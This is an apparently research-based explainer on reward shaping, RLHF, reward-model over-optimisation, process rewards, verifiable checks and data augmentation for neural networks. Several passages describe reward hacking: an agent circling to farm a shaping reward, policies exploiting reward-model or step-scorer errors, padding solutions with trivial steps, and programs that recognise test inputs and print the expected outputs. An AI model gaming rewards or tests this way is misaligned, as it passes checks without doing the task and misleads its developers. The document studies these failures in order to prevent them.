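In reinforcement learning, a reward that matches the developer's goal often comes too rarely for the system to learn from. A robot that gets 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise may wander for a million steps without earning a reward. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, developers often replace such rewards with denser ones, which experts usually find by trial and error. Adding intermediate rewards is called reward shaping.

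Reward design can easily go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal.

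A corridor with four cells shows the same fault on a small scale. The agent starts in cell 0, each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends in cell 3 with a reward of 10. Future rewards are not discounted (discount factor γ = 1). Walking straight to the end takes three steps, for a total reward of 10 − 3 = 7. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step to the right raises this total to 16. But stepping back from cell 1 to cell 0 and forward again now gives −2 for the two steps and a bonus of 3. Each such detour adds 1 to the total, so the best policy never reaches the end.

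The repair is to charge for steps back exactly what the bonus pays for steps forward. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let Φ be 0, 3 and 6 in cells 0, 1 and 2, and 0 in the final cell. A step to the right between the first three cells now earns 3 extra, a step to the left loses 3, and the last step loses 6. The totals are:

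| Path | Original reward | Flat bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the end | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| One detour | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Ten detours | −13 | 26 | −13 |

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best. For an episode that passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_N, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Let U be the original return, the sum of γ^i R_i over the steps i = 0 to N − 1. The return with the bonus is

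U_Φ = Σ_i γ^i [R_i + γΦ(s_{i+1}) − Φ(s_i)]

Write out the potential terms. Φ(s_1) appears as +γΦ(s_1) in the first step and as −γΦ(s_1) in the second, Φ(s_2) appears as +γ²Φ(s_2) and −γ²Φ(s_2), and so on. Everything between the two ends cancels:

U_Φ = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The agent does not choose where it starts, so −Φ(s_0) is the same for every policy. If Φ(s_N) = 0, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change, even among suboptimal ones.

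The requirement that final states have zero potential matters when an episode can end in more than one place. In an example from Grześ, one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For an agent one step away from both, with γ = 1 and a current potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000 for the first exit and 110 for the second, so the agent prefers the worse exit. Setting both potentials to zero restores the correct order. The same requirement applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. If the corridor agent runs out of time in cell 2 and that cell keeps its potential of 6, the agent keeps a bonus for a trip it did not finish.

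Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any bonus that is not potential-based can make a worse policy look best. The theorem doesn't show how to choose a good potential. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, which would make learning easy but is seldom known to the developer. Distance to the goal is a common substitute. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as using the potentials as initial value estimates. Potential-based shaping is in effect a better first guess that saves compute in reaching the same best policy, so the compute-equivalent gain describes it well.

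Google DeepMind (2020) correctly attributes the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. Making that reward potential-based would not have been enough to fix the behaviour, because the points for targets would have cancelled out over the race and left only the underlying reward for racing well, which someone would still have had to write.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

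Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer to an arbitrary request. People can often say which of two answers they prefer, however, and a model can learn to predict their choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
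2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. PPO trained the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the reward model r minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

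If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the reward model gives the contractor's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the rejected answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. During PPO, the reward for an answer was its score minus a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model.

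The contractors preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so some of InstructGPT's advantage came from GPT-3 giving the wrong kind of reply without them. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

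Two features of the test favoured InstructGPT. The contractors who judged the models had also written and ranked the training data, and the prompts came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, and that the results changed little on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. But contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned the average preferences of one group.

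The new objective also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the PPO updates reversed most of the drop. Public benchmarks were a poor guide to what customers wanted, however. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time over a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a large collection of public benchmark tasks.

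### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and PPO searches for answers that score highly whether or not people would like them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this search goes on too long. Human judgements at that scale would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with scores from a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised for the proxies' scores and tracked the gold score.

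They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_init) over the tuned model's answers, where π and π_init are the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to an answer. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This gives a KL divergence from the original model of log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is the square root of that divergence. Gao and colleagues proposed that the true score changes by d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. They based the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain in true score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing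 among about 1,400 answers, and falls back to zero at d = 5, while the proxy score keeps rising.

Random error in the proxy would explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it does not readily explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger proxies were more robust, and training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely learned anything. In the same experiments, a penalty on divergence like InstructGPT's worked no better than stopping early.

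The gold model was itself a model of human judgement, so the experiment leaves out a further source of error, the difference between what people choose and what they want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much preference data the search needs. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

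√min(log M, K)

The data and the budget limit each other. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation exploits the proxy's errors without any real gain. The law fitted the results well (R² between 0.97 and 0.99) in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the improvement achieved with 10,000 comparisons would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons, since log M has to quadruple.

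That figure applies to comparisons collected once, from the original model. Gao and colleagues calculated that with k rounds of optimisation and new comparisons after each, the final score would be higher by βd log k if the coefficients stayed the same from round to round. Training a new reward model on the current model's answers also gives it examples of whatever the previous reward model failed to penalise.

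### Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

For a mathematics problem, a reward can depend on the final answer or on every step of the solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models of both kinds. For the step-based one, people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model built on GPT-4. The reward model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A ten-step solution with every step at 0.95 scores 0.60, and lowering one step to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.06.

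Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by having it pick one solution from many. The step-based model's picks were correct for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, with 100 solutions to choose from, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-based model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Because the two large models had been trained on different solutions, they repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical data, and the step-based model still did better. An earlier study had found the two kinds about equal on easier, primary-school problems.

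None of these experiments trained the model that writes the solutions, so they do not show what happens when reinforcement learning optimises the step scores directly. *VeriGate* (2026), citing work from 2025, warns that a model trained this way can exploit systematic errors in the step scorer without reasoning any better. The corridor example also suggests that if the reward adds up the points for each correct step, a model can earn more by writing trivial steps, such as restating the question. Lightman and colleagues' product of step scores avoids this, because an extra step can never raise it. A potential-based version would set Φ to the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from the current point, so that a step earns something only if it improves that chance.

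### Checks and rubrics

A reward can come from a program that compares a final answer with a known solution or runs a test suite. DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that this is very effective, and it avoids the scoring errors that are usually the weakness of a learned reward. But a check can still differ from the goal. It can reward a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, or a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving anything. The weakness of tests lies in the cases nobody thought to include.

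*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such checks to single steps. The model builds its solution from components with declared input and output types, and a program verifies every step against those declarations. This requires no step labels or learned judge. However, the checks mainly test structure, so a component that should return a list of dates would pass even if the dates were wrong.

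Rubrics cover tasks with no single right answer. A rubric lists the criteria for one request. For a question about a headache, the criteria might be that the answer mentions the common causes, names the symptoms that need urgent care and does not recommend a drug without asking about allergies. A second model marks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Separate criteria are easier to mark reliably than overall quality, and a person can read the list and find what is missing. But the marker is still a learned model, so Gao and colleagues' results suggest that enough optimisation would exploit its errors and any gaps in the list.

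### When saved compute cannot express the gain

The compute-equivalent gain is based on the assumption that the old system could reach the same score with more compute, which is often false when the objective changes. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT began the story. GPT-3's reply is a plausible continuation, since a web page that contains one writing prompt may well contain others. More compute would make GPT-3 better at predicting such pages but would not necessarily make it write the story.

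The figure also depends on the score used. Judged by the contractors' preferences, InstructGPT's gain is above 135, the ratio between 175 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, if both base models trained on the same amount of text. No upper limit is known, because nobody has found a size at which plain GPT-3 matches InstructGPT. Judged by the reading and translation tests, the gain from PPO alone was below 1. Ouyang and colleagues' summary, that human feedback helped users more than a hundredfold increase in model size did, fairly describes the preference result but does not measure saved compute.

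Epoch AI could calculate a gain for reasoning models because scores on the benchmarks it used also rise with pretraining compute. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate is based on next-token loss, so it cannot capture a change like InstructGPT's. By that measure, multi-token prediction would appear slightly harmful wherever Mellum2's result holds. Estimates based on next-token loss will therefore understate the contribution of better objectives, however good their data.

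Fine-tuning and PPO for the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days (5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP), or 1.8% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3. This excludes the contractors' work, which cannot be counted in FLOP.

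## Data augmentation

Even with the right objective, a large network can memorise a small set of labelled examples and do badly on new ones. Labelling more examples takes time and money, so developers often use data augmentation instead. This assumes that, for the task, some transformation leaves the right answer unchanged or changes it in a known way.

### The assumption as a loss function

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a left-right flip, so cat recognition is invariant to flips. In other tasks the answer transforms along with the input, which researchers call equivariance. If a Go board is turned by 90 degrees, the best move turns with it. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. It skipped this step for AlphaZero, a later program that also played chess, because pawns move in only one direction.

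Ordinary training lowers the average loss over n examples. With augmentation, the average also runs over transformations:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i avg_T ℓ(f_θ(T x_i), T y_i)

Here f_θ is the network, ℓ is the loss on one example, and T is a transformation from a set that the developer chooses. T y_i is the transformed answer, which is y_i if the task is invariant to T. In practice the program draws a new T each time it uses an example, so a pass over the data takes the same FLOP as without augmentation, but the network rarely receives the same input twice.

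Suppose a developer turns each handwritten digit upside down half the time. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6, and an upside-down 9 looks like a 6 but keeps the label 9. If both digits are equally common, the shape "6" now has the label 6 half the time and 9 the other half. On these shapes, a network can do no better than giving each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69, regardless of its size or training time. Tilting the digits by up to 15 degrees would do no harm, so the developer's mistake was the range of rotations.

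Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of a similar mistake in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* Training on 48,000 handwritten digits with random left-right flips worked only as well as training on 12,000 to 19,000 digits without flips. For handwritten letters, where a flipped "b" looks like a "d", 48,000 examples with flips were equivalent to about 8,000 without.

### Crops, colours, mixup and RandAugment

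AlexNet, the 2012 image network, had 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training photographs, so it was at serious risk of overfitting. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of the 2012 paper, used two kinds of augmentation to reduce this risk. One cut a random 224-by-224-pixel patch from each 256-by-256 image and flipped half of the patches, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each photograph, though most overlap heavily. Without the patches, the network overfitted so badly that the researchers would have had to use a much smaller one.

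The other kind of augmentation shifted the red, green and blue values of a whole image along the directions in which colours vary most in the training set, which roughly imitates a change of lighting. It lowered the error rate of the network's first guess by more than one percentage point. Augmentation at test time, by averaging the predictions for ten patches of each image, lowered the first-guess error from 39.0% to 37.5%, and the error of the best five guesses from 18.3% to 17.0%.

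Mixup, from 2017, blends two training examples, labels included:

x̃ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

ỹ = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

Mixup blends two training images and their labels, using a weight λ between 0 and 1. The program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which for small α usually gives values close to 0 or 1. With λ = 0.7, a cat and a dog become a double exposure labeled "70% cat, 30% dog". Ordinary photographs don't look like this, and nobody knows the correct label for such an image. The method assumes that the prediction should change linearly between two examples. That is a weaker justification than the one for flips, but in the original tests mixup lowered the error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 5.6% to 4.2%.

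By then there were so many useful transformations that choosing among them had become a research problem. AutoAugment (2018) searched for good combinations with reinforcement learning, which took thousands of GPU-hours on a small version of the task. RandAugment (2019) replaced the search with two numbers, N and M. For each image, the program picks N transformations at random from a list of 14, such as rotation, shearing and contrast changes, and applies them all with strength M. On ImageNet, this brought a large EfficientNet to 85.0% accuracy, one point above the same network with ordinary crops and flips. The best strength increased with the size of the network and the dataset, so a search on a small version of the task would have found settings that were too weak. Text has no list of equally safe transformations, and developers who want more text usually have a model rewrite documents.

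### Regularisation and invariance

One explanation for these gains treats augmentation as regularisation, meaning anything that discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Christopher Bishop gave it a mathematical form in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Take a linear model that predicts w·x, and add random noise ε to each input, with mean 0 and variance s² in every entry. The squared error is then

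(w·x + w·ε − y)²

On average over the noise, the cross term vanishes and (w·ε)² becomes s²|w|², which leaves

(w·x − y)² + s²|w|²

Training on noisy copies gives the same result as training on clean examples with a penalty on large weights. For a neural network, this is approximately true, and the penalty is instead on how steeply the output changes with the input.

The other explanation is that augmentation teaches the network an invariance. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, proved that for squared error the augmented loss splits exactly into two terms:

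augmented loss = error of the averaged prediction + variance of the prediction across transformations

Suppose the right answer is 1 and a network predicts 0.9 for an image and 0.5 for its mirror image. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. This average is the sum of the squared error of the mean prediction, (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and the variance of the two predictions, 0.04. The variance is zero only if the network is perfectly invariant, so gradient descent on the augmented loss pushes the network towards invariance.

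In Bishop's linear model the variance term is s²|w|², so the two explanations describe the same term. They differ on whether invariance is the whole benefit. If it were, a network that is invariant by construction would do as well without augmentation as an ordinary network does with it. Geiping and colleagues tested this with three kinds of flip-invariant image network. All three did worse than an ordinary network trained with random flips when the number of training images was small or moderate, and caught up only as the number grew.

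Another test treated ten images as ten separate classes and trained a network to recognise rotated versions of each. Flipping and cropping the images both helped, cropping greatly, even though neither can produce a rotated version.

Geiping and colleagues attribute the additional benefit to gradient noise, which tends to lead training to flat minima, where small changes in the parameters barely raise the loss. Random flips and crops made the gradients late in training almost twice as noisy, and the minimum was flatter. With four fixed versions of each image, the noise hardly changed and the minimum was no flatter than without augmentation. On a closely related dataset, though, using four fixed versions helped as much as having 2.9 times as many images, compared with 3.8 times for fresh random versions. Flatness can therefore explain only part of the gain, most of which comes from the extra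 variety of examples.

Direct measurements confirm that networks learn the invariance. In *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025), a Transformer trained on only 100 examples overfitted badly without augmentation. With random rotations of the training structures, its training and validation losses stayed almost equal, and its predictions depended far less on a protein's orientation.

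### What augmentation is worth in real data

Geiping and colleagues measured the exchange rate between augmentation and real images. They trained a reference network without augmentation on datasets of increasing size, which gave a curve f_ref of accuracy against the number of images, and a second network with augmentation, which gave f_aug. Augmenting x images is then worth

f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x

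extra real images. This is the same idea as the compute-equivalent gain, with images in place of FLOP. The table gives the total worth of 48,000 augmented images as a multiple of 48,000. One column uses test images of the same kind as the training images, and the other uses similar photographs that had gone through slightly different processing.

| Augmentation | Same kind of test image | Slightly different test images |
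|---|---|---|
| Left-right flips | 1.88 | 1.66 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 |
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 |
| RandAugment | 2.49 | about 4 (extrapolated) |
| Random colour changes | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 |

Transformations that distort the image, such as blur and RandAugment, helped more when the test images differed from the training images. On a third test set, made up of artificially corrupted photographs, RandAugment did better than the reference network would have with any number of ordinary training photographs, according to the fitted curve. This result somewhat overstates RandAugment's benefit, because some of the corruptions resemble the augmentations.

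The benefit fades as real data accumulates, and it fades fastest for the strongest augmentations. TrivialAugment, a relative of RandAugment that applies one random transformation to each image, was worth about 100,000 extra images when Geiping and colleagues combined it with flips and crops on 50,000 real ones. Its value dropped quickly as they added more real images. Flips alone were worth less at their best but still helped at 350,000 images, though that result is extrapolated from a dataset of about 190,000.

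The explanation is that some transformations distort the images. When Geiping and colleagues replaced every image with a single flipped or unflipped version, the dataset lost almost none of its value. Replacing every image with one TrivialAugment version cut its value to 0.72. The extra variety outweighs this distortion when there are few images, but with many, the real images supply the variety and the distortion remains. Large datasets can also already contain the transformed versions. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), networks that sharpened images of turbulent flow became more nearly equivariant to rotation as their training data grew, even without augmentation.

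*How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) trained Vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on 1.3 million labelled photographs and on a larger set of about 13 million. It tested 28 combinations of mixup, RandAugment and regularisation methods such as dropout. The best models trained on the small set with these methods were about as accurate as the same models trained on the large set without them, so the methods improved accuracy about as much as using roughly ten times the data. This gain came from augmentation and regularisation together, although augmentation helped in many more cases.

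Steiner and colleagues ran 300 passes over the small dataset and 30 over the large one, which takes about the same FLOP. They found that reaching a given accuracy took roughly as much compute with either method, so augmentation saved almost no compute (a gain of about 1x).

With 30 passes over the 13 million photographs, almost any augmentation or regularisation hurt all but the largest models. When training was ten times longer, it helped more models but still hurt the small ones. A network trained on each image only a few times has little chance to memorise it, so augmentation just makes the task harder.

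Augmentation also replaces less data than the tenfold figure suggests. When Steiner and colleagues fine-tuned models for 19 other tasks, those trained on the larger set did clearly better at equal compute. Training from scratch on about 3,000 pet photographs never came close to fine-tuning a model already trained on millions of other images, regardless of the amount of augmentation or training.

### Reinforcement learning from images

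An agent that learns from camera images collects its own training data slowly and reuses the same frames many times. Two papers from 2020 showed how much this had limited such agents' performance. One of them, RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data), applied random crops and other transformations to the frames without changing the learning algorithm. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, ordinary algorithms with this change outperformed more complicated methods that learned a model of the environment or had extra objectives. In video games with randomly generated levels, augmentation also improved play on levels the agent had not seen.

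DrQ shifted each frame by up to four pixels and also used the shifts inside the learning rule. Its network Q learns from a target, as DQN's does, but DrQ averages the target over K shifted copies of the next frame s′:

y = r + γ · (1/K) Σ_k Q(T_k s′, a′_k)

where r is the reward, γ discounts later rewards and a′_k is the action the agent would take on seeing copy k. It also averages the loss over several shifted copies of the current frame. Two copies of each were enough. The average makes the target less noisy, because the true value of a situation doesn't depend on a few pixels of camera position.

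The DrQ paper also tested image-processing networks from several earlier papers in the same agent. Without augmentation, the larger networks did much worse, but with random shifts they all did about equally well. Some of the apparent difference between architectures was therefore due to overfitting. Both papers mostly counted the frames an agent needed, so they measured savings in experience rather than FLOP.

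The assumption behind the method still has to fit the task. Shifting the picture is safe when a robot walks across a plain background, but flipping a frame from a driving game turns a left bend into a right one, so the program would have to mirror the steering action too.

### Augmentation against built-in symmetry

If a developer knows a symmetry exactly, the architecture can guarantee it. An equivariant network satisfies f(Tx) = T f(x) for every transformation T in the symmetry and every setting of its parameters. The simplest construction runs an ordinary network on every transformed copy of the input, undoes the transformation on each output and averages the results. Most designs instead restrict or share the parameters, as a convolution does for shifts. An equivariant network does not have to learn the symmetry from data, but it usually needs more arithmetic per parameter.

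Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared building symmetry into the model with teaching it through augmentation. They used simulated collisions between solid objects, where the physics stays the same if the scene is rotated, reflected or shifted. Their equivariant Transformer used about 61 FLOP per parameter per token, against 6 for a standard one. In one series of runs, they fixed the training compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP and varied the amount of data. With little data, the equivariant model did far better than the standard Transformer, but augmenting the data with random transformations closed the gap when training made thousands of passes over it. With so much data that each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead.

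In another series they varied compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP with practically unlimited data. The best loss was 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard Transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one, where C is compute in FLOP. The equivariant model's loss was about half the standard model's at every compute level they tested. By these formulas, the standard model would need about 12 times the compute to match an equivariant model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. But these are idealised FLOP, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant model ran less efficiently on the chips, so its real advantage could be much smaller.

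AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structures of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 2 placed atoms in space with an equivariant module, whose output rotates and shifts with its input. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced it with an ordinary network that starts from noisy atom positions and removes the noise. They had found that the old module was awkward to use for general molecules and that simplifying it reduced accuracy only slightly. According to *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, which describes an open model of the same kind, AlphaFold 3 randomly rotates and shifts the input before each denoising step, in both training and use.

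AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2's version for protein complexes. This is evidence that built-in symmetry is unnecessary, but not that removing it helps, because much else had changed too. Many later models have also dropped built-in symmetry. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several, all Transformers for molecules or materials, and gives simpler code and lower computational cost as the main reasons.

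Shen and colleagues found one reason why this works by measuring how much of the loss came from imperfect symmetry in three ordinary networks for molecules. The share usually fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, whether the network had 1 million parameters or 400 million. In a protein model similar to AlphaFold 3, it later rose to as much as 6% at some noise levels. Equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code is less optimized, so Shen and colleagues argue that ordinary ones may reach a lower loss in the same GPU time.

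But the 2% counts only the error that averaging over rotations would remove. An equivariant network might also have a lower error in its averaged prediction, which this measure would not include. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a gap of this second kind. They trained four families of networks on up to 34 million molecules to predict the molecules' energies and the forces on their atoms. The loss fell with compute C as C^−0.14 for the family with no built-in rotational symmetry and as C^−0.40 for the one with the most detailed treatment of it. Halving the loss therefore took about 130 times as much compute for the first family and less than 6 times as much for the second. The exponents came in the same order when they measured GPU-hours.

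Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested whether augmentation could raise the ordinary network's slope to match the equivariant network's. They trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Without random rotations the ordinary network overfitted, and with them it improved as quickly as if every example had been new. Its slope was still 0.14, so the equivariant network's lead kept growing. Averaging the ordinary network's predictions over several rotations at test time lowered the loss by a constant factor but did not change the slope. In this experiment augmentation made up for the missing data, as it did for Brehmer and colleagues, but it did not replace built-in equivariance.

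Some of the difference in slope may come from other features of these designs. The four families also differ in how many atoms each computation involves, and the ordinary family was not a Transformer, because Transformers trained unstably on this task. All the models were small enough to fit on a single chip. Results from other studies are mixed. On a small set of molecules, *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found a steeper improvement with built-in symmetry, but augmentation was sometimes more accurate when data was scarcest. For left-right flips of photographs, *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) reports that large equivariant networks matched or beat ordinary ones with half the FLOPs, so built-in symmetry does not always require more compute.

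A wrong symmetry does more damage in the architecture than in data augmentation, because training cannot undo it. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, trained tiny networks to label points on a ring whose true pattern repeats at regular angles. Networks that averaged over the wrong angles did worse than networks with no constraint. In the same study, an augmented network exactly matched the equivariant one once it also averaged over the right angles at test time, because both then compute the same average in training and in use. The study is small and exploratory, but the result about the wrong symmetry is its clearest.

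### Contrastive learning, where augmentation sets the objective

In all of these cases the labels define the task and augmentation adds examples of it. SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020, has no labels. From each of N photographs the program makes two random versions, or views, and a network turns each of the 2N views into a list of numbers z. For two views i and j of the same photograph, the loss is

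ℓ_{i,j} = −log [ exp(s(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

where s measures the similarity of two lists and τ is a temperature. This is the next-token loss in another setting: the network has to pick out the other view of the same photograph from the 2N − 1 candidates. A simple classifier trained on the resulting representation reached 76.5% on ImageNet, about as good as a standard ResNet-50 trained with all the labels.

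The choice of transformations determines what the network learns. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network trained with crops alone can match views by colour and learn little about objects. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. In SimCLR, where the distortion is part of the objective, strengthening it raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7% when it was used to augment data for a network trained with labels.

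It makes more sense to count SimCLR's transformations as a change of objective, because they determine which pairs of images the network is trained to treat as the same thing. Augmenting labelled data changes the examples but leaves the task fixed. When the SimCLR team included rotation among the transformations, a classifier using the network's final output could tell how far an image had been turned only 25.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A classifier using an earlier layer was right 67.6% of the time, which is one reason the team discarded the last layers after training.

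A bad choice of transformation is also harder to notice in SimCLR, because it trains without labels. If a developer trains on labelled digits and turns some of them upside down, the loss on 6s and 9s stays high, which reveals the mistake. SimCLR would learn to represent a 6 and a 9 in the same way, and the developer might find out only when testing the network on labelled digits.

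## Selecting, rewriting and generating training text

An image's label is separate from its pixels, so flipping the image can change the pixels without changing the label. In language-model pretraining, each token is both part of the input and the correct answer for the position before it, so editing a text changes the answers too. The edited text is a good example only if it still reads like real text and keeps its meaning, and no simple rule ensures that. Deleting "not" from "do not take with alcohol" produces dangerous advice, and a synonym table that pairs "bank" with "shore" can turn "the bank raised interest rates" into "the shore raised interest rates."

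A few mechanical changes are safe but add limited variety. A program can split the same text into different tokens without changing any characters. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that this helped only when a model had trained on the same text many times, and it takes more compute because the text becomes longer in tokens. A program can also hide random input tokens while the model learns to predict the true next token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that this helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Stronger changes require judging meaning, and for billions of documents only another language model can do that.

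Developers select, rewrite and generate training text. Selection discards documents that are poor or that duplicate others in the corpus. In rewriting, a model rephrases an existing document, while in generation it writes new text, such as a problem with its solution. Only rewriting counts as data augmentation, because it makes an extra example from an existing one and is supposed to preserve its content. Rewriting can overlap with generation, as when a model turns a news report into an arithmetic problem. Both are also close to distillation.

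### Quality filters

Open corpora take most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that also contains menus, advertisements and lists of keywords. Older filters remove such material with rules, for example by dropping pages on which few lines end in punctuation, while newer filters use a classifier.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a test bed in which only the dataset varies. Researchers choose one of five scales, filter a pool of 469 billion to 15.7 trillion tokens drawn from a corpus of 240 trillion, and train a standard model with a fixed recipe. The most effective filter in their tests works like this:

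1. Collect about 200,000 good examples. Li and colleagues used questions and answers written for training chatbots, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.
2. Collect as many random web pages that have passed the rule-based filters.
3. Train fastText, a very small classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words, to tell the two sets apart.
4. Score every page and keep the top 10%.

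They compared this with other filters on models of 1.4 billion parameters. The score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result:

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 27.5 |
| Pages that many other pages link to | 26.1 |
| Pages that a language model judges helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

The choice of good examples mattered more than the type of filter. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with chatbot and forum texts as the good examples and 35.7 with Wikipedia. Many benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so a filter that favours this format may partly be selecting for the test. But leaked test questions do not explain the gain. When Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they detected with MMLU, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

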